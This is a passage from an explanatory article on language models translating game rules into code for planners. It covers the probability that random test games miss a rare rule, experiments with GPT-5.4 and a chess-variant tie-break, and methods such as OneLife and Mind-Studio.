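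All 20 programs written from complete rules passed, but their planners still scored 0.024 below par, so small writing errors probably explain some of the 0.154 loss. Subtracting 0.024 leaves 0.130, which is still more than the hand-written version lost. Aguilar Martín attributes the excess to further flaws in the programs.

### The chance that a test misses a rule

If a random game reveals the missing rule with probability r, then N independent games all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − r)^N. In that case, a program that lacks only this rule agrees with every recorded move and passes. If the planner then loses κ points per game because of the missing rule, the expected loss is κ(1 − r)^N points per game.

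For the tie-break, r is 0.0253. A sample of 40 games misses it with probability 0.36, so the expected loss is 0.36 × 0.091, or about 0.033 points per game. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5 per cent would take 117 games. With five games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, the chance would be 88 per cent.

Aguilar Martín changed the move limit to vary how often the tie-break occurs in random play. The last column assumes the playing cost stays at 0.091.

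| Move limit | Random games decided by the tie-break | Chance that 40 games miss it | Expected loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20.8% | 0.0001 | 0.000 |
| 60 | 10.7% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.36 | 0.033 |
| 120 | 1.1% | 0.63 | 0.058 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 0.77 | 0.070 |

Some evidence suggests that the harm from leaving out the move limit stays constant as the limit rises. When the limit rose from 30 to 100 moves, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44 to 7 per cent, while the share of skilled games that reached it showed no clear change. But leaving out a rule would do little harm if skilled players seldom reached it either.

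The formula applies to a single rule that is already missing. It does not predict how often people forget to write a rule down, or how often a language model mistranslates one they did write. Suppose the text lacked ten rules, each as rare as the tie-break and independent of the others, and the designers added every rule that their 40 games revealed. On average, between three and four would still be missing, and the chance of having found all ten would be about 1 per cent.

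The drop in performance from a faulty program depends on the planner and its opponent, so Aguilar Martín had to measure it. Its upper limit comes from linking the random draws of two games, one played by a planner with the true rules and the other by a planner with the faulty program, as in the coupling argument for learned probabilities. Both planners make the same moves until the search reaches a position that the program gets wrong. The drop is therefore at most the chance that the search reaches such a position at some point in a game. The search includes positions that never occur in the game, so checking only the positions on the board may not be enough.

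### Where no gap appeared

Aguilar Martín first looked for this fault in small games with complete rules and did not find it. Programs for a larger tic-tac-toe, the chess variant without the tie-break and a board game called Trike either failed the test or passed it and agreed almost perfectly with the true rules on the positions their planners visited. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect a planner.

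Finding a rule that was rare in random games but important in skilled ones took some searching. In Connect Four, every rule that strongly affected a planner's results also decided at least 12 per cent of random games, so 40 random games would almost certainly reveal it. The chess variant had such a rule because skilled players survive much longer than random ones.

The experiments show that a program can pass every test and still lose, but they do not measure how often this happens in practice. They come from a single-author preprint, and the author chose the rule because it was likely to have this effect. The arithmetic of missed rules applies regardless of that choice, whenever the test games rarely reach the positions that the planner reaches. A planner that plays much better than a random player will often reach positions that random games rarely do.

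### More examples did not supply the rule

No learner can recover the tie-break from a sample that never shows it, so Aguilar Martín tried adding examples. In one trial, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini received 54 transitions from real play that involved the tie-break, and up to 12 rounds of correction. Their programs matched only 95.9 per cent of the test transitions, which exposed the fault, but neither model added the missing rule. With a set of 120 artificial positions, the accuracy of GPT-5.4's program fell to 0.4 per cent, because it got parts of the game wrong that it had previously got right.

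In a larger experiment, the two models wrote 120 programs from samples of 40, 120 or 200 games, with new games for each round of correction. None of the programs contained the tie-break. A flaw in the software could explain this, because its error messages left out the correct results. Aguilar Martín fixed the messages and repeated the test with 12 programs. All 12 still lacked the rule, although nine got almost everything else right.

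Once the text included the rule, the model wrote it correctly on the first attempt, and its planner scored 0.53 against a planner with the true rules. Aguilar Martín concludes that language models translate rules in this task rather than infer them.

The experiments may also have discouraged inference. In one trial, another model, Claude Sonnet, identified the mismatched results but kept the draw because it matched the written rules. Following an incomplete rulebook despite conflicting data is different from being unable to find the pattern. Aguilar Martín also allows that stronger models might find it.

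Tests that do not need the true game have the same weakness if they rely on the same text. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (Serapio, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to write game programs. Part of the model's training score comes from about five scenarios per game, which a larger model writes from the rules. The scenarios deliberately cover boundary cases, such as turn limits, that random games may seldom reach. But if the rules omit a tie-break, the scenarios will probably omit it too.

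### Testing the positions a planner reaches

Testing on skilled games makes an omission much easier to find. When Aguilar Martín added records of skilled play in the chess variant, about two transitions involved the tie-break. They lowered the program's accuracy to 99.96 per cent, which fails a test that requires 100. If a quarter of skilled games revealed a missing rule, the chance that none of ten such games revealed it would be about 6 per cent.

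A separate game, Beacon, shows the effect at its most extreme. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, which determines their only safe move at each turn. Any other move loses immediately. After eight safe moves each, the players guess each other's type, which they can work out from the moves they saw. Careful players always reach the guess, while random players reach it in about one game in 65,536.

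Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function for Beacon that was correct until the final guess and then always returned the wrong type. It passed all 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games, but a planner using it lost all 1,200 of its games. Replacing one of the random test games with a game played by a competent planner produced four errors, and the function failed the test.

This remedy looks especially good in Beacon because every competent game reaches the faulty part. Other games may need more than one such test. If 100 skilled games reveal no error, designers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of such games would reveal one, provided they finished the program before drawing the test games. This result applies only to play like that in the test, so a planner with a different style might still reach an error.

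The competent player in Beacon planned with the true rules, but designers who already have those rules in a program don't need a language model to write another. Designers without them could use records from human experts, or let the new planner play in the real environment and compare each result with what the language model's program predicted. The planner may make serious mistakes while it plays.

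A test that compares only full game states cannot detect errors in what each player can see, however well the players choose their moves, so hidden information needs a separate test. In one experiment, Aguilar Martín hid the centre square of tic-tac-toe from both players but left that rule out of the text. The resulting program updated the board perfectly, scoring 100 per cent on the transition test, but correctly reported what each player could see only 2 per cent of the time.

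### Learned laws with weights

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes OneLife, a method for settings where no rules are given, which learns them from a single run through a dangerous environment. A language model explores for as long as it survives, and a language model then proposes small laws to explain what changed at each step. Each law is a piece of code with a condition and an effect. For example, one law might apply whenever a zombie is nearby and predict which way it will move.

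The laws give probabilities, and OneLife learns how much weight each one deserves. If several laws make predictions about the same attribute, the probability of a value v is

p(v | s, a) ∝ Π φᵢ(v | s, a)^θᵢ

The product runs over the laws that apply, φᵢ is the probability that law i gives to v, and θᵢ is the law's weight. Suppose only one law applies, and it gives a probability of 0.8 that the zombie moves towards the player and 0.2 that it moves away. A weight of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. A weight of 0.5 changes the 0.8 to 0.67, a weight of 2 changes it to 0.94, and a weight of 0 makes both directions equally likely.

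OneLife chooses the weights by maximum likelihood. For each attribute, it adjusts only the weights of the laws that made a prediction about it, so a zombie's unexpected step does not change the weight of the law for the player's movement. The formula can correct a law that is too confident, but not one that rules out something that can happen, because the whole product is 0 if any law with a positive weight gives an outcome probability 0. OneLife also assumes that all attributes change independently once the state and action are known, much like the version of CASSANDRA that earned only half as much in the coffee shop.

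Khan and colleagues tested OneLife in a version of Crafter, a survival game with tools, resources and monsters. They mixed each true next state with several that the game's rules make impossible, such as one in which the player crafts a pickaxe without the materials. OneLife gave the true state the highest probability 18.7 per cent of the time. The figure was 13.0 per cent for the same laws without fitted weights, 10.8 per cent with weights fitted by the method of an earlier system, PoE-World, and 8.5 per cent for random guessing. OneLife also did better than the PoE-World version in 16 of 23 scenarios. But it still ranked an impossible state above the true one in more than four cases out of five, so a planner can't treat these laws as exact rules.

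The laws can still be good enough to compare two very different plans. Khan and colleagues simulated a good plan and a poor one in each of three scenarios, with some plans running more than 30 steps, and OneLife picked the better plan each time. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. In the zombie scenario, OneLife forecast a reward of 1.67 for the poorer plan, which actually earned 1.0. The better plan earned 2.0, but an error that large could have misled the planner if the two plans' true rewards had been closer.

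### Accurate previews and game scores

In many video games, the visible state leaves out something that affects what happens next. *Mind-Studio*, by Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), has a language model write a complete simulator for such games from recorded moves and a short file describing the game's objects, actions and layout. The researchers tested the method on four Atari games and measured the simulators' accuracy on the states that a planner visited.

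At each decision, the software tried each available action, holding it for 8 or 16 frames, in both the written program and the real game. A prediction counted as correct only if the player's character ended on exactly the same pixel in both. The planner was another language model, which received the program's predictions before choosing an action.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the model's predictions for the chosen actions were correct 48.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for PoE-World. The planner completed five of eight subgoals with either model, and did the same when it used the real game for its previews, so better predictions alone could not have raised its score.

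Dong and colleagues compared pairs of models with different accuracy across all four games and five planners. The more accurate model led to a better game score in 16 of the 56 comparisons, the same score in 28 and a worse one in 12. Chance has a large effect on these scores. In *Assault*, for example, one planner scored 84 with the written program and 21 with previews from the real game.

The written programs are also deterministic, although enemies in these games can move or reappear at random. Because each program predicts only one next state, an action can look safe in the preview and still lead into an enemy, and the preview gives the planner no probability for that outcome.
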